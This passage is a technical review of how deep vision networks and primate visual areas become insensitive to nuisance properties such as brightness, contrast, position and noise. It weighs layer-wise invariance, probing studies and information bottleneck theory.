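The bound grows in proportion to the depth m, so adding layers does not tighten it. The invariance comes from the width of the averaging window. Later layers of wavelets in Mallat's network recover some of the fine detail that averaging erases, in a form that survives averaging. With suitable wavelets, and with all layers included, the representation keeps the full norm of the image. It also keeps contrast, because doubling the image's values doubles every coefficient, and the plain average preserves local brightness. The theorem therefore covers position and small deformations but not lighting. In an ordinary classifier, the window widens with depth, so invariance to position can increase with depth even though depth itself is not the cause.

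The second theory comes from a group that includes Tomaso Poggio. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, consider transformations that form a group, such as rotations within the picture plane. Let I be an image, t a stored pattern called a template, and g a transformation. Comparing a transformed image with a template gives the same number as comparing the original image with the template transformed the opposite way:

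⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩

A network can therefore store rotated copies of a template, compare a new image with each of them and pool the results. Suppose the comparisons with four copies, each a quarter-turn apart, give 5, 1, 0 and 2. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn reorders these numbers, perhaps to 2, 5, 1 and 0, but their average is still 2 and their maximum is still 5. The stored templates make the pooled result invariant without any earlier examples of this object rotating.

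Anselmi and colleagues prove that the pooled results can also distinguish images that are not rotations of one another, which a constant output could not do despite being invariant to everything. The number of templates needed grows only logarithmically with the number of images. Unlike Mallat's network, this method requires normalising the comparisons by the lengths of the image and the template, which cancels contrast. Each module covers only its own window, and stacking modules extends the range. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) likewise describes later layers that combine local invariances into more global ones.

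The exact theory does not cover some changes. A face turning away from the camera is not a group transformation of the picture, because parts of the face disappear. Anselmi and colleagues obtain approximate invariance in such cases if the templates come from similar objects. Noise and heavy blur fit the theory even less well, since neither has an inverse that could be applied to a template.

### Early measurements and learned pooling

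In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, an early study, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) measured whether invariance grows with depth. They set a threshold for each unit (a single feature) so that the unit fired on about 1 per cent of random inputs. They then slightly transformed inputs that strongly activated the unit, and divided its firing rate on these transformed inputs by its rate on random inputs. A ratio of 1 means no invariance, and the maximum is about 100.

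In stacked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their own input, the invariance score rose only modestly over three layers. Deeper layers gained invariance to rotation and lost a little invariance to shifts. The score rose more in a network with built-in convolution and pooling.

| Transformation | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted stripes | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotated stripes | 52.3 | 77.8 |
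| Shifts in natural video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth in natural video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The pooling units covered 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer and 31 by 31 in the second, so the same movement was smaller relative to the area a second-layer unit covered. Neither network learned from labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did not test lighting, noise or blur.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, smoothly deformed test images by about one pixel and measured how much the classifiers' features changed. They divided this change by the change from random noise of the same overall size. Before training, the ratio was about 1 at every depth. After training, it fell steadily from layer to layer, and at the output of modern networks it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

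Architecture alone therefore does not provide this invariance, but it seems to matter for learning it. In a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, the ratio R rose during training. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, R correlated closely with the test error, which was roughly 0.2·√R.

In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) found that trained networks become less sensitive to deformations and more sensitive to noise, and both changes lower the ratio of the first sensitivity to the second. They traced the reduced sensitivity to deformations to two kinds of learned pooling. In one, a filter with nearly equal weights averages neighbouring positions, even in a layer that has no built-in pooling. In the other, a layer adds up features that detect transformed versions of one pattern, much as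 Anselmi and colleagues proposed.

To separate the two kinds of pooling, Tomasini and colleagues shuffled the connections between features in successive layers but left each filter intact, which destroys pooling across features and preserves pooling across positions. The ratio still fell with depth, but less than before, so the networks use both kinds. In VGG networks trained on ImageNet, training made the filters smoother in every layer except the first. This exception makes sense because first-layer filters cancel the mean of their inputs, so they cannot also average them.

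The growing response to noise is hard to explain if invariance simply accumulates across layers. Pooling averages out zero-mean noise, but not after rectification, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the noise with a positive mean. The average of 100 independent noise values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is typically within about 0.1 of zero. If the values are rectified first, their average is about 0.4, and further pooling does not reduce it.

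Tomasini and colleagues analyzed a task in which a network classifies artificial images of two bright pixels by the distance between them. They predicted that sensitivity to noise grows in proportion to A, the effective width of the window that feeds a feature, while sensitivity to deformation falls as 1/A² in a network without strides and as 1/A in one with strides. Measurements on trained networks matched these predictions. A constant offset from rectified noise would appear as a shift in feature means, so it may be one source of the late shifts that Schneider and colleagues found in ResNet-50.

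Invariance also did not build up steadily in other measurements. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes earlier work in which invariance to rotation, rescaling and flips was greatest in the middle layers. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that some units in early layers of VGG-19 were already almost completely invariant to phase, the position of a pattern's light and dark stripes.

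### Brightness, contrast and orientation in VGG-16

Muratore and colleagues measured the loss of information about specific image properties across a whole network. They compared a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet with one that had random weights, and sampled 250 units from each layer. For each of 1,500 ImageNet validation images, they recorded each unit's activation and the properties of the image patch that feeds it. Brightness was the patch's mean pixel value, and contrast was the mean output of a standard edge filter. They sorted activations and properties into 20 bins each, estimated the mutual information between them, and divided it by the property's entropy. A value of 1 would mean that the unit's activation determines the property.

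They took a patch's orientation to be the direction with the most power in its Fourier spectrum. For corners, they used the two most prominent directions. Many patches have no clear edge, so they kept only the 200 units and the 500 images (400 for corners) with the strongest edges or corners.

| Property | Trained network | Comparison with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Falls at every step, with a large loss in the first layer | Also falls with depth, but more gradually |
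| Contrast | Peaks at the third convolutional layer, then falls sharply | Higher in the first layers, lower in the last |
| Orientation | Peaks at the fifth convolutional layer, then falls sharply | Shows no such peak; ends up lower than with random weights |
| Corners | Peaks at the fifth convolutional layer, then falls more slowly | Shows no such peak |

The trained network loses brightness information early because its filters sum to nearly zero. Random weights also average closer to zero as filters take in more inputs, which explains the slower decline in the untrained network. The explanation given above does not apply to contrast here, because the standard VGG-16 has no normalisation layers.

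Muratore and colleagues therefore asked whether training causes the later losses. They kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer and replaced all later weights with random ones. Brightness information then stayed higher than in the fully trained network. Contrast information grew through the random convolutional layers and dropped only at the second fully connected layer. The trained weights must therefore be responsible for where the network loses contrast information, since the architecture does not force the loss to happen there. Information about the object's class stayed low for about half the network and rose steeply towards the end.

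These measurements are of single units, while the data processing inequality applies to whole layers. Information about contrast in single units can therefore rise with depth without violating the inequality, and after it later falls, several units together may still reveal the contrast. The measurements are also hard to compare across depths, because a unit in the first layer takes input from 3 by 3 pixels and one near the end takes input from the whole scene. A late unit that responds strongly to class also varies more for reasons other than contrast, which lowers its information about contrast even if its response to contrast is unchanged.

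### How much loss comes from the architecture

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the effects of architecture and learning in each layer. For nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. They scored the decoder by R², the share of the input's variance that it recovers on new images. They then replaced the layer's weights with random ones, kept the same inputs, and fitted a new decoder.

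Among layers whose filters span more than one position, R² fell from about 1 in the first to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of the nine networks. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

Effective compression was a better guide than depth to how well a layer preserved its input, as measured by R². Spiridonov and colleagues define it as the number of directions that hold 98 per cent of the input's variance, divided by the number of features in the output. Its rank correlation with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. Depth was often a poor guide. Its correlation with R² was −0.97 in VGG-16 but only −0.28 in ResNet-50, where wide and narrow layers alternate. Among four ResNet-50 layers of identical shape, the one with the lowest effective compression had the highest R². Their effective compressions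 were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38 respectively.

Trained weights made little difference on average. Spiridonov and colleagues added four networks trained on small CIFAR images, and across all 13 networks the mean difference in R² (trained minus random weights) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18. The difference was negative in ten networks, so trained weights usually preserved slightly less. In ResNet-50 it was −0.003, apparently because opposing effects cancelled. Giving random weights the directions of the trained ones raised R² by 0.035, while copying the trained weights' relative strengths and copying their sparse activity each lowered it by about 0.02.

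This comparison doesn't capture the full effect of training, because both sets of weights received inputs from the same trained earlier layers, which had already removed some of the information. In the last layer of VGG-16, R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the layers, the difference between the two networks was almost the same with random weights, so it came from the inputs. A late layer can pass on nearly all of what it receives when earlier layers have left little of the original image.

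R² also gives most weight to directions with large variance, so a faint trace of the camera could disappear with almost no effect on the score. In a ResNet, skip connections can carry information past a layer even if the layer's own output loses it. The results support the idea that narrow layers tend to lose detail, but they do not show which nuisances disappear.

### What the training images teach

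Suppose a feature that raises the score for "dog" also increases with brightness. Dogs in dim photographs then get lower scores and produce a larger loss, so training adjusts the weights to reduce the effect of brightness on the score. This works only if the training set contains dogs in both bright and dim pictures. Data augmentation adds such variation by cropping, flipping or recolouring a picture while keeping its label. The features themselves need not become invariant in either case, because the loss depends only on the class scores. A network can instead keep brightness in a direction that the classifier ignores, which is called factorization.

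Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that augmentation mattered more for invariance to shifts than the number of pooling layers or the size of the filters. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, also found that architecture was secondary, but they attributed invariance mainly to the natural variation in the training images. They measured invariance in the penultimate layers of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Their score is (b − d)/b, where d is the cosine distance between the features of an image and those of its transformed version, and b is the distance between the features of an image and those of a transformed version of another image chosen at random. A score of 1 means complete invariance.

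Training increased invariance to shifts and to changes in appearance such as brightness. It left average invariance to zooming unchanged and reduced invariance to rotation and shear. Standard augmentation improved invariance to shifts only slightly and had little or no clear effect on the rest. The two studies are compatible if augmentation matters mainly where the dataset lacks variation, since ImageNet already shows objects in many positions. Petrini and colleagues also found that stability to deformation depended only mildly on augmentation.

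Part of the increase in Bouchacourt and colleagues' score may come from better separation between classes, which raises b even if d stays the same. The scores for rotation and shear fell despite any such effect, so their decline is stronger evidence of a change in invariance. ImageNet photographs of one class differ mostly in appearance, and training increased invariance to the transformations that account for these differences and reduced it for others.

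### What this explanation predicts

If invariance builds up layer by layer, the response to a nuisance should decline gradually, beginning before the last layer and before the last stage of training. The decline need not start at the first layer. In VGG-16, the information that single units carry about contrast and orientation rises across layers before it falls, which resembles the mid-network peak that Gabetni and colleagues found in a vision transformer.

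Some of the decline in sensitivity should also appear in a network with random weights. It does for changes in brightness in VGG-16, but not for the small deformations that Petrini and colleagues tested, where training produced the entire decline.

If this explanation is right, late layers should be least sensitive to changes that the architecture cancels, such as added brightness, and to changes that vary within classes in the training set. They should respond little to a new scanner whose images differ from the old ones by a uniform offset, even if the network was never given images from that scanner. They should still respond clearly to a scanner that adds an unfamiliar noise pattern, because the filters don't cancel the noise and the network couldn't have learned to cancel it from the training images.

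## Nuisance properties that remain readable in deep layers

In the best-known test, an object's position, size and pose all became easier to read with linear probes as depth increased, both in monkeys' brains and in a network trained only to categorise objects. If every layer removed a little of each nuisance, these properties should have become harder to read.

### Position, size and pose along the visual pathway

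Primates recognise objects with a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Later areas separate categories better, and their neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field. The standard account predicted that, as a result, IT would lose information about an object's position and orientation. Yamins (2017), in *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation*, describes how Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo tested that prediction in 2016.

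They generated 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories, including planes, faces and tables. Position, size and pose varied at random, and each object stood in front of an unrelated photograph. The researchers recorded spikes at about 300 sites in macaque V4 and IT, between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared. They averaged the spike counts over 25 to 50 showings of each image and fitted a separate linear readout for each property. They fitted the same readouts to the raw pixels and to a computer model of V1.

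IT gave better readouts than V4 and the V1 model for every property, including category, horizontal and vertical position, size, aspect ratio and rotation about three axes. V4 also gave better readouts than the V1 model for most properties.

A six-layer convolutional network trained to categorise ImageNet photographs behaved similarly. On the same test images, readouts of position, size and rotation improved from layer to layer. Position readouts also improved as training progressed, although the network was trained only to predict the correct category.

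No layer can add information about the picture, so these gains are in usable information. A further test suggests that they come from separating objects from their backgrounds. With simple striped patches on a grey background, the V1 model gave better readouts of position and orientation than V4 or IT. Position is easy to read from an early layer when the picture contains nothing else. To locate a plane in front of a forest, a network must first separate the plane from the trees, which is also a large part of recognising it.

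Pose does not always become easier to read in deeper layers. *Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs* (2015) took a pretrained network and estimated the pose of objects photographed on a turntable. Readouts from high layers were about 63 per cent accurate even though training had used no pose labels, but lower layers did better, perhaps because the turntable images contain little clutter. Further training the network to categorise these objects improved categorisation but made pose harder to read. In both experiments, though, the high layers kept a good deal of information about pose.

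### A network that uses the nuisance

In ImageNet photographs, an object's position and pose may carry some information about its category, so keeping them could help a network classify the image. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, ruled this out by randomising position and pose in the training images too. Each image contained one intact digit or item of clothing, from 20 classes, among scrambled fragments of seven others. The intact object's horizontal location, vertical location, scale and orientation each took one of two values.

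The networks had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and processed each image in four time steps. From the second step on, each layer's previous output also influenced that layer and all earlier ones, including the input. Five networks trained only on the categories averaged 81.2 per cent accuracy. Linear readouts could recover location, scale and orientation at every layer and step. Their accuracy, averaged over layers and properties, rose from 65.2 per cent at the first step to 73.0, 82.5 and 84.9 per cent at the next three. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

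The increase appeared even at the input, because feedback gradually removed the clutter there. This added no information about the object's location but made the location easier to read.

Thorat and colleagues also tested whether the networks used this information. They replaced the feedback for one image with feedback from a copy in which, for instance, the object was somewhere else. As a control, they changed the feedback by the same amount in a random direction. In feedback to the convolutional layers, false information about location, scale or orientation reduced accuracy more than the control did. In feedback to the input, false information about location mattered at the third and fourth steps. These networks therefore used properties unrelated to the label to classify images, so training can improve accuracy by preserving those properties. A network without feedback might do something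 similar across layers, but they did not test that.

### What training enhances and suppresses

The results for colour and texture are less favourable. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They then trained networks to classify one of the three, so the other two were nuisances in the strict sense. They used a ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network that ends in three fully connected layers.

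Linear probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, with random weights, identified colour perfectly and shape and texture well above chance. Training made the target property easier to read unless the probes already identified it perfectly. It made the other properties harder to read, though the probes still identified them above chance.

In AlexNet, the nuisances became harder to read as activations passed from the last convolutional layer through the fully connected layers. This happened with random weights too, so training cannot explain the whole decline. Hermann and Lampinen had also narrowed the fully connected layers, to 29 units in the experiment with three properties, which may have made the decline larger than in a standard AlexNet.

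A property could become less readable during training even if it predicted the label. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable after training, but shape was less readable in some layers of AlexNet than before training. Training favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which was also their order of readability in networks with random weights.

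The layer-by-layer explanation predicts this kind of suppression, but the suppression is partial. The result is also consistent with those on position. Making colour easier to read would do little to help a shape classifier, since colour was readable from the start, whereas finding an object in clutter requires processing that also helps to identify it.

### Invariance and factorization

Suppose a layer has two features, and the classifier uses the first to separate dogs from cats. Averaged over the weather, dogs lie at (1, 0) and cats at (−1, 0). Clear weather moves each picture's features by some vector, and fog moves them by the opposite one. The table shows four possibilities.

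| Direction of the weather's effect | Clear dog | Foggy dog | Clear cat | Foggy cat | Invariance | Factorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | Undefined |
| At right angles to class | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Diagonal | (1.7, 0.7) | (0.3, −0.7) | (−0.3, 0.7) | (−1.7, −0.7) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Along the class direction | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

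The last two columns use scores that researchers have applied to brains and networks. Let var(n) be the variance that a nuisance n causes in the features, and var(all) the variance from all sources:

invariance = 1 − var(n) / var(all)

factorization = 1 − var(n, within the directions used by everything else) / var(n)

In practice, "the directions used by everything else" are those that hold 90 per cent of the variance due to other properties. In the second row, the first feature gives the class and the second gives the weather, and neither interferes with the other. In the last row, a foggy dog and a clear cat have identical features. The weather moves the features equally far in both rows, so the invariance score is the same for both.

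Both scores rose from V4 to IT in macaque recordings made with images that varied object identity independently of pose and background. To test whether factorization matters, researchers rotated the average responses to the objects into the directions in which responses to a single object varied. This changes the second row into something like the last, without changing the amount of variation around each average. After the rotation, a readout identified the object much less accurately. Srinath, Ni and colleagues likewise report orthogonal directions for object features in V4 of two monkeys in *Orthogonal Neural Representations Support Perceptual Judgments of Natural Stimuli*.

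In artificial networks, the factorization and invariance scores did not always rise together. The test images varied the object's pose, the camera's viewpoint, the background or the lighting, one at a time. At the final layer, trained networks factorized all four more strongly than a ResNet-50 with random weights did. Invariance typically rose only for background and lighting, and fell for pose and viewpoint. This matches what Bouchacourt and colleagues found with different transformations, and better separation between objects may again account for part of the rise in invariance.

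Other measurements suggest that late layers do not keep class and nuisance fully independent. *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2021) found that five networks encoded colour and form almost independently in early layers, but that the two interacted more in later ones. The interaction was much stronger in networks trained on object categories than in networks with random weights.

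In *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (2021), Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam measured tolerance by testing whether the relationships among objects survive a transformation. Tolerance rose from lower to higher areas of the human visual system but fell from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. The relative strength of identity and other features also differed between brains and networks. They suggest that networks may simply group all pictures of an object under one label, without keeping the relationships among objects constant.

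A layer can have both strong factorization and strong interaction. Suppose the example has a third feature, and the weather moves dogs along the second feature and cats along the third. Neither movement affects the class direction, so the factorization score is still 1, but the effect of fog depends entirely on the animal. A linear probe trained on both animals can detect the weather from the sum of the second and third features, while one trained only on dogs would learn nothing that helps with cats. A monitor trained to recognise fog in a few classes may therefore fail on the rest, even if the layer retains the information for all of them.

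### Why single units can mislead

A linear probe combines many units, so it can succeed in late layers even though Muratore and colleagues found that single units of VGG-16 lose information about contrast there. Suppose that a change in contrast raises the activation of each of 1,600 independent units by a tenth of its standard deviation. One unit then separates high from low contrast with an AUROC of 53 per cent, barely above chance. The sum of the units separates them with an AUROC of 99.8 per cent, because it shifts by four of its own standard deviations. The shift grows in proportion to the number of units, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

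*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* reports on networks that model human decisions in a task with a target and distractors next to it. In the last two convolutional layers, single units carried less information about the directions of the target and the distractors, but both directions could still be read accurately from the whole population. The code had apparently changed from separate groups of units for each direction to one spread over many units.

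A loss of nuisance information in single units is therefore weak evidence that the whole layer has lost it. Probe success is also limited evidence, since a probe can succeed more often at a deeper layer even if that layer has lost information overall. For example, a late layer might discard the exact outline of every leaf in the background while making the position of the plane easy to read. A measure of total information, such as how well one can reconstruct the layer's input, would reflect the lost details but not the easier access to the plane's position.

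### Position is not noise

The increase in readability with depth is best established for position, size and pose. It may not extend to a colour cast or sensor noise, which a network can estimate without first finding an object. A linear readout can estimate a colour cast from the pixels by subtracting the average blue value from the average red one, so later layers have little to improve. The strength of zero-mean noise is not a linear function of the pixels, but one layer of small filters followed by rectification can make it readable, because rectified noise has a positive average.

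The evidence supports the view that these nuisances remain readable in deep layers, but not that they become more readable. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour remains partly readable after training on shape. For noise, blur and other corruptions, the best of Gabetni and colleagues' trained detectors still worked well at a late block. Because that detector was nonlinear, its success shows that the information is present but not that it has its own direction. Single-unit measurements cannot settle the question for image contrast.

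The probing experiments also tested only properties that varied during training. Training on such data can teach the network to suppress a nuisance, or to represent it along a direction that doesn't interfere with the class. If every training image came from the same scanner, training wouldn't push the network to do either with scanner differences.

### Detectors that look only along class directions

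A nuisance property can be readable in the penultimate layer and still have no effect on the classifier's output. The classifier computes its scores as Wz + b, where z is the feature vector, W contains the weights and b contains a constant for each class. If fog moves the features by Δ, the scores change by WΔ. The class probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so with C classes they respond to at most C − 1 linearly independent directions of feature space.

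A CIFAR-10 network with 512 penultimate features has at least 503 directions in which those features can move without changing any probability. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so it has at least 1,049 such directions. ViT-B/16 has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so it may have no such direction, although the weights in some directions may still be small.

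A detector based on the highest class probability cannot pick up movement in these directions, however large, but a distance that uses all the features can, and so can a probe trained to recognise fog. This could explain why Arnal and colleagues' test usually detected strongly blurred digits from the last dense layer but rarely from the class confidences.

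## The information bottleneck explanation

A classifier needs only the information in an image that is relevant to the label. According to the second explanation, training removes the rest, including information about fog, which has nothing to do with whether the animal is a dog. Late layers would then be insensitive to fog in the strongest of the three senses, because they have lost the information about it.

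### The objective and the compression phase

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general way of summarising data. Let x be the input, y the label and z a representation of x, which may involve some randomness. In the form that Achille and Soatto use, the best representation minimises

H(y | z) + β·I(z; x)

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains after observing z. The second is the information that z holds about the input, weighted by β. If β is large enough, the best z ignores the input altogether. As β approaches zero, the first term takes priority and the best z is a minimal sufficient representation. It is sufficient because I(z; y) = I(x; y), and minimal because no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(z; x). Minimality is measured by information, not by the number of features. Achille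 and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, point out that a representation can have far more dimensions than the data and still hold less information.

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks approximate this objective, and in 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby published an experiment that seemed to confirm this. They trained a small network to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. Its units used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into. Early in training, the layers gained information about both the label and the input. Later, their information about the input slowly fell.

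Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the two phases fitting and compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. They also argued that compression explains why deep networks do well on new inputs.

### From minimality to invariance

Achille and Soatto supply the link between compression and nuisances. Let n be a nuisance, independent of the label y, that affects z only through the input x. The label and the nuisance can then reach z only by way of the picture, so the data processing inequality gives

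I(z; y, n) ≤ I(z; x)

The chain rule for information splits the left-hand side into two parts:

I(z; n) + I(z; y | n) ≤ I(z; x)

Because n and y are independent, learning n first leaves the uncertainty about y at H(y), and it can only help in reading y from z afterwards:

I(z; y | n) = H(y) − H(y | z, n) ≥ H(y) − H(y | z) = I(z; y)

If z is sufficient, I(z; y) equals I(x; y), and the result follows:

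I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The right-hand side is the information the layer holds about the picture beyond what the label requires. Suppose there are ten equally likely classes and each picture fully determines its label. The label then requires log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so a sufficient layer that holds 12 bits about the picture can hold at most 12 − 3.32 = 8.68 bits about any nuisance. If half the pictures show fog, its presence or absence is one bit of information, which is well within the bound. The bound forces some loss of that bit only when the layer holds less than 4.32 bits about the picture. At 3.82 bits, for example, the layer can keep at most half a bit about the fog.

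The bound limits every nuisance, but it is almost an equality for the nuisance, mentioned in the opening section, that covers everything the label leaves open. For that nuisance,

I(z; n) = I(z; x) − I(x; y) − ε

where ε lies between zero and H(y | x), and is zero if the picture settles the label. A sufficient representation therefore carries no information about this all-inclusive nuisance exactly when it is minimal. The equivalence does not extend to each nuisance separately. A layer with 8.68 surplus bits might spend them all on the background and none on fog, and it would then be fully invariant to fog without being minimal.

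Achille and Soatto also conclude that the last layer is more insensitive to nuisances than all the earlier ones, provided that each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it and that the last layer is still sufficient. But the data processing inequality guarantees only that the last layer is at least as insensitive, since a layer may pass on everything it receives.

A guaranteed reduction in nuisance information requires a bottleneck between two layers. The bottleneck can come from a reduction in dimensions, as in pooling, or from noise, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. If only 6 of the 12 bits pass through and the next layer is still sufficient, that layer can carry at most 2.68 bits about a nuisance. Achille and Soatto warn that more layers are not always better, because keeping the last layer sufficient becomes harder as a network grows.

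### What ordinary training minimises

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which corresponds to the first term of the objective. This loss does not penalise the network for retaining information about the input. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this seems to undermine the theory and respond with an argument about the weights.

Under certain conditions, stochastic gradient descent favours weights that store little information about the training set. In particular, some variants favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so the weights need little precision. Achille and Soatto represent this lack of precision by multiplying each weight by random noise. Noisy weights can pass on only a limited amount of information about a picture. For the last layer z_L of a network, the limit is

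I(z_L; x) ≤ the smallest value, over the earlier layers k, of dim(z_k)·[g(α_k) + 1]

Here dim(z_k) is the number of features in layer k, α_k measures the noise in its weights, and g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)). The result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

The limit is loose. With 512 features per layer and noise of about 10 per cent on every weight (α = 0.01), it is roughly 2,400 bits, while a ten-class label needs only 3.32 bits, so a network can satisfy the limit and still be far from minimal. The limit also applies to a noisy version of the network, not to the fixed weights used in practice. Achille and Soatto add that the first layers often discard the most information and the last ones pass on most of what they receive, so even on their account late layers may be insensitive because of what early layers discard.

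When training explicitly penalizes information in the weights, classifiers behave as the theory predicts. Achille and Soatto pasted ten small squares at random positions over handwritten digits, trained classifiers with penalties of different strengths, and estimated how much information the last convolutional layer contained about the squares. As the penalty grew, this information fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. They made the estimate with a second network trained to match features with patterns of squares, and they note that it is not guaranteed to be accurate.

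The evidence is less direct for ordinary training. *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (2021) tracked the information in the weights of small networks trained with plain cross-entropy and stochastic gradient descent. This information rose steeply within the first iterations and then slowly declined, with all four activation functions tested. This supports the first half of Achille and Soatto's argument. The second half, which goes from the weights to the features, still depends on the loose limit.

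*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether random updates cause the compression of features. Saxe and colleagues trained the same tanh networks with updates computed from the whole training set, which are not random, and found similar compression. They also objected that the original argument does not follow logically, because random updates spread out the weights that different training runs would reach, and this need not make the input harder to infer from the features of any one trained network.

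Another of their experiments suggests a simpler way for training to remove nuisances. They trained a linear network, one without activation functions, on 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were irrelevant. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, even though its total information about the input kept rising. The fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. Irrelevant inputs add errors to the output, and training reduces those errors, which explains the fall without any penalty on information.

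So a layer can lose information about nuisances while its total information grows, and a plot of the total would not show this loss. The evidence is limited, though, because the network was linear and the irrelevant inputs were separate from the relevant ones, whereas fog and a dog in an image share the same pixels. To get finite values, Saxe and colleagues also had to calculate information as if each feature contained a fixed amount of noise, so "loss" here means that the response to the irrelevant inputs shrank relative to that noise.

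### Information in a network without noise

Most trained classifiers add no noise when in use. The mutual information between a continuous input and a layer of sigmoid units is then infinite, as the opening section explained, and training cannot reduce it. The same is true of tanh units, which raises the question of what quantity Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw fall.

Saxe and colleagues answer with a model of a single unit, which multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. They then sort the output into one of 30 bins. When the weight is small, all outputs are near zero and fall into a few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread out and the estimated information rises. When the weight is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are in use and the estimate drops to about one bit. The exact output still determines the input because tanh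 is strictly increasing, so the information is lost in the binning.

ReLU's output has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive outputs over more bins. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the original experiment, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

Treating the dataset as the full set of possible inputs makes the information finite, but the bound still cannot explain why late layers are less sensitive to nuisance shift than early ones. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, notes that most networks give different features to any two different images in a dataset. In such a network, every layer holds log₂ N bits about a set of N images, both before and after training. For 10,000 images in ten equal classes, this is 13.29 bits, so the bound allows 9.97 bits of nuisance information in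 both the first and last layers.

Binned estimates do change during training, because they depend on the geometry of the features. Dividing every feature by ten changes the estimate as much as making the bins ten times wider, even though multiplying by ten would recover the original features. Clustering also lowers the estimate, since inputs that lie close together share a bin. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* examined this by adding a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, which made the information finite and barely affected the network's performance. It then showed that inputs also cluster in ordinary noiseless networks, and that the binned estimate measures this clustering.

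The choice of estimator explains much of the disagreement that followed. Of the 20 studies Geiger reviewed, five found no compression and nine found inconsistent results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adapted to the range of activity, unlike those in the original experiment. It found that some ReLU networks compress and others do not, depending on their random starting weights, and that compression can come before fitting. Averaged over 50 starting points, the ReLU networks showed no distinct phases. Geiger advises against comparing results from different estimators, since they measure different things under the same name.

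Geometric compression still matters for nuisance shift. If images of dogs in fog land in the same tight cluster as images of dogs in clear weather, a detector based on distance will miss the fog. Achille and Soatto's bound doesn't cover this effect, because it limits information about the nuisance, not distances between representations.

### Networks that lose nothing

The bound on information in successive layers permits equality, and some networks achieve it by design. Geiger points to networks that are invertible and still classify well. The best known is i-RevNet, whose input one can compute exactly from its final features, before the linear classifier. A simplified block shows how this works. Split the features into two halves, a and b, and let the block output

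(b, a + F(b))

where F can be any function, including a stack of convolutions and rectifications. Suppose a = 5, b = 2 and F(2) = 7. The output is (2, 12). To invert the block, read off b = 2, compute F(2) again and subtract it from 12 to get 5. F itself need not be invertible.

In such a network, the last features contain all the information about fog, camera and background that the pixels did. Classification therefore does not require losing information. A late layer that responds weakly to fog may still contain the information about it, but the fog may be harder to decode, or the features of foggy and clear images may be closer together.

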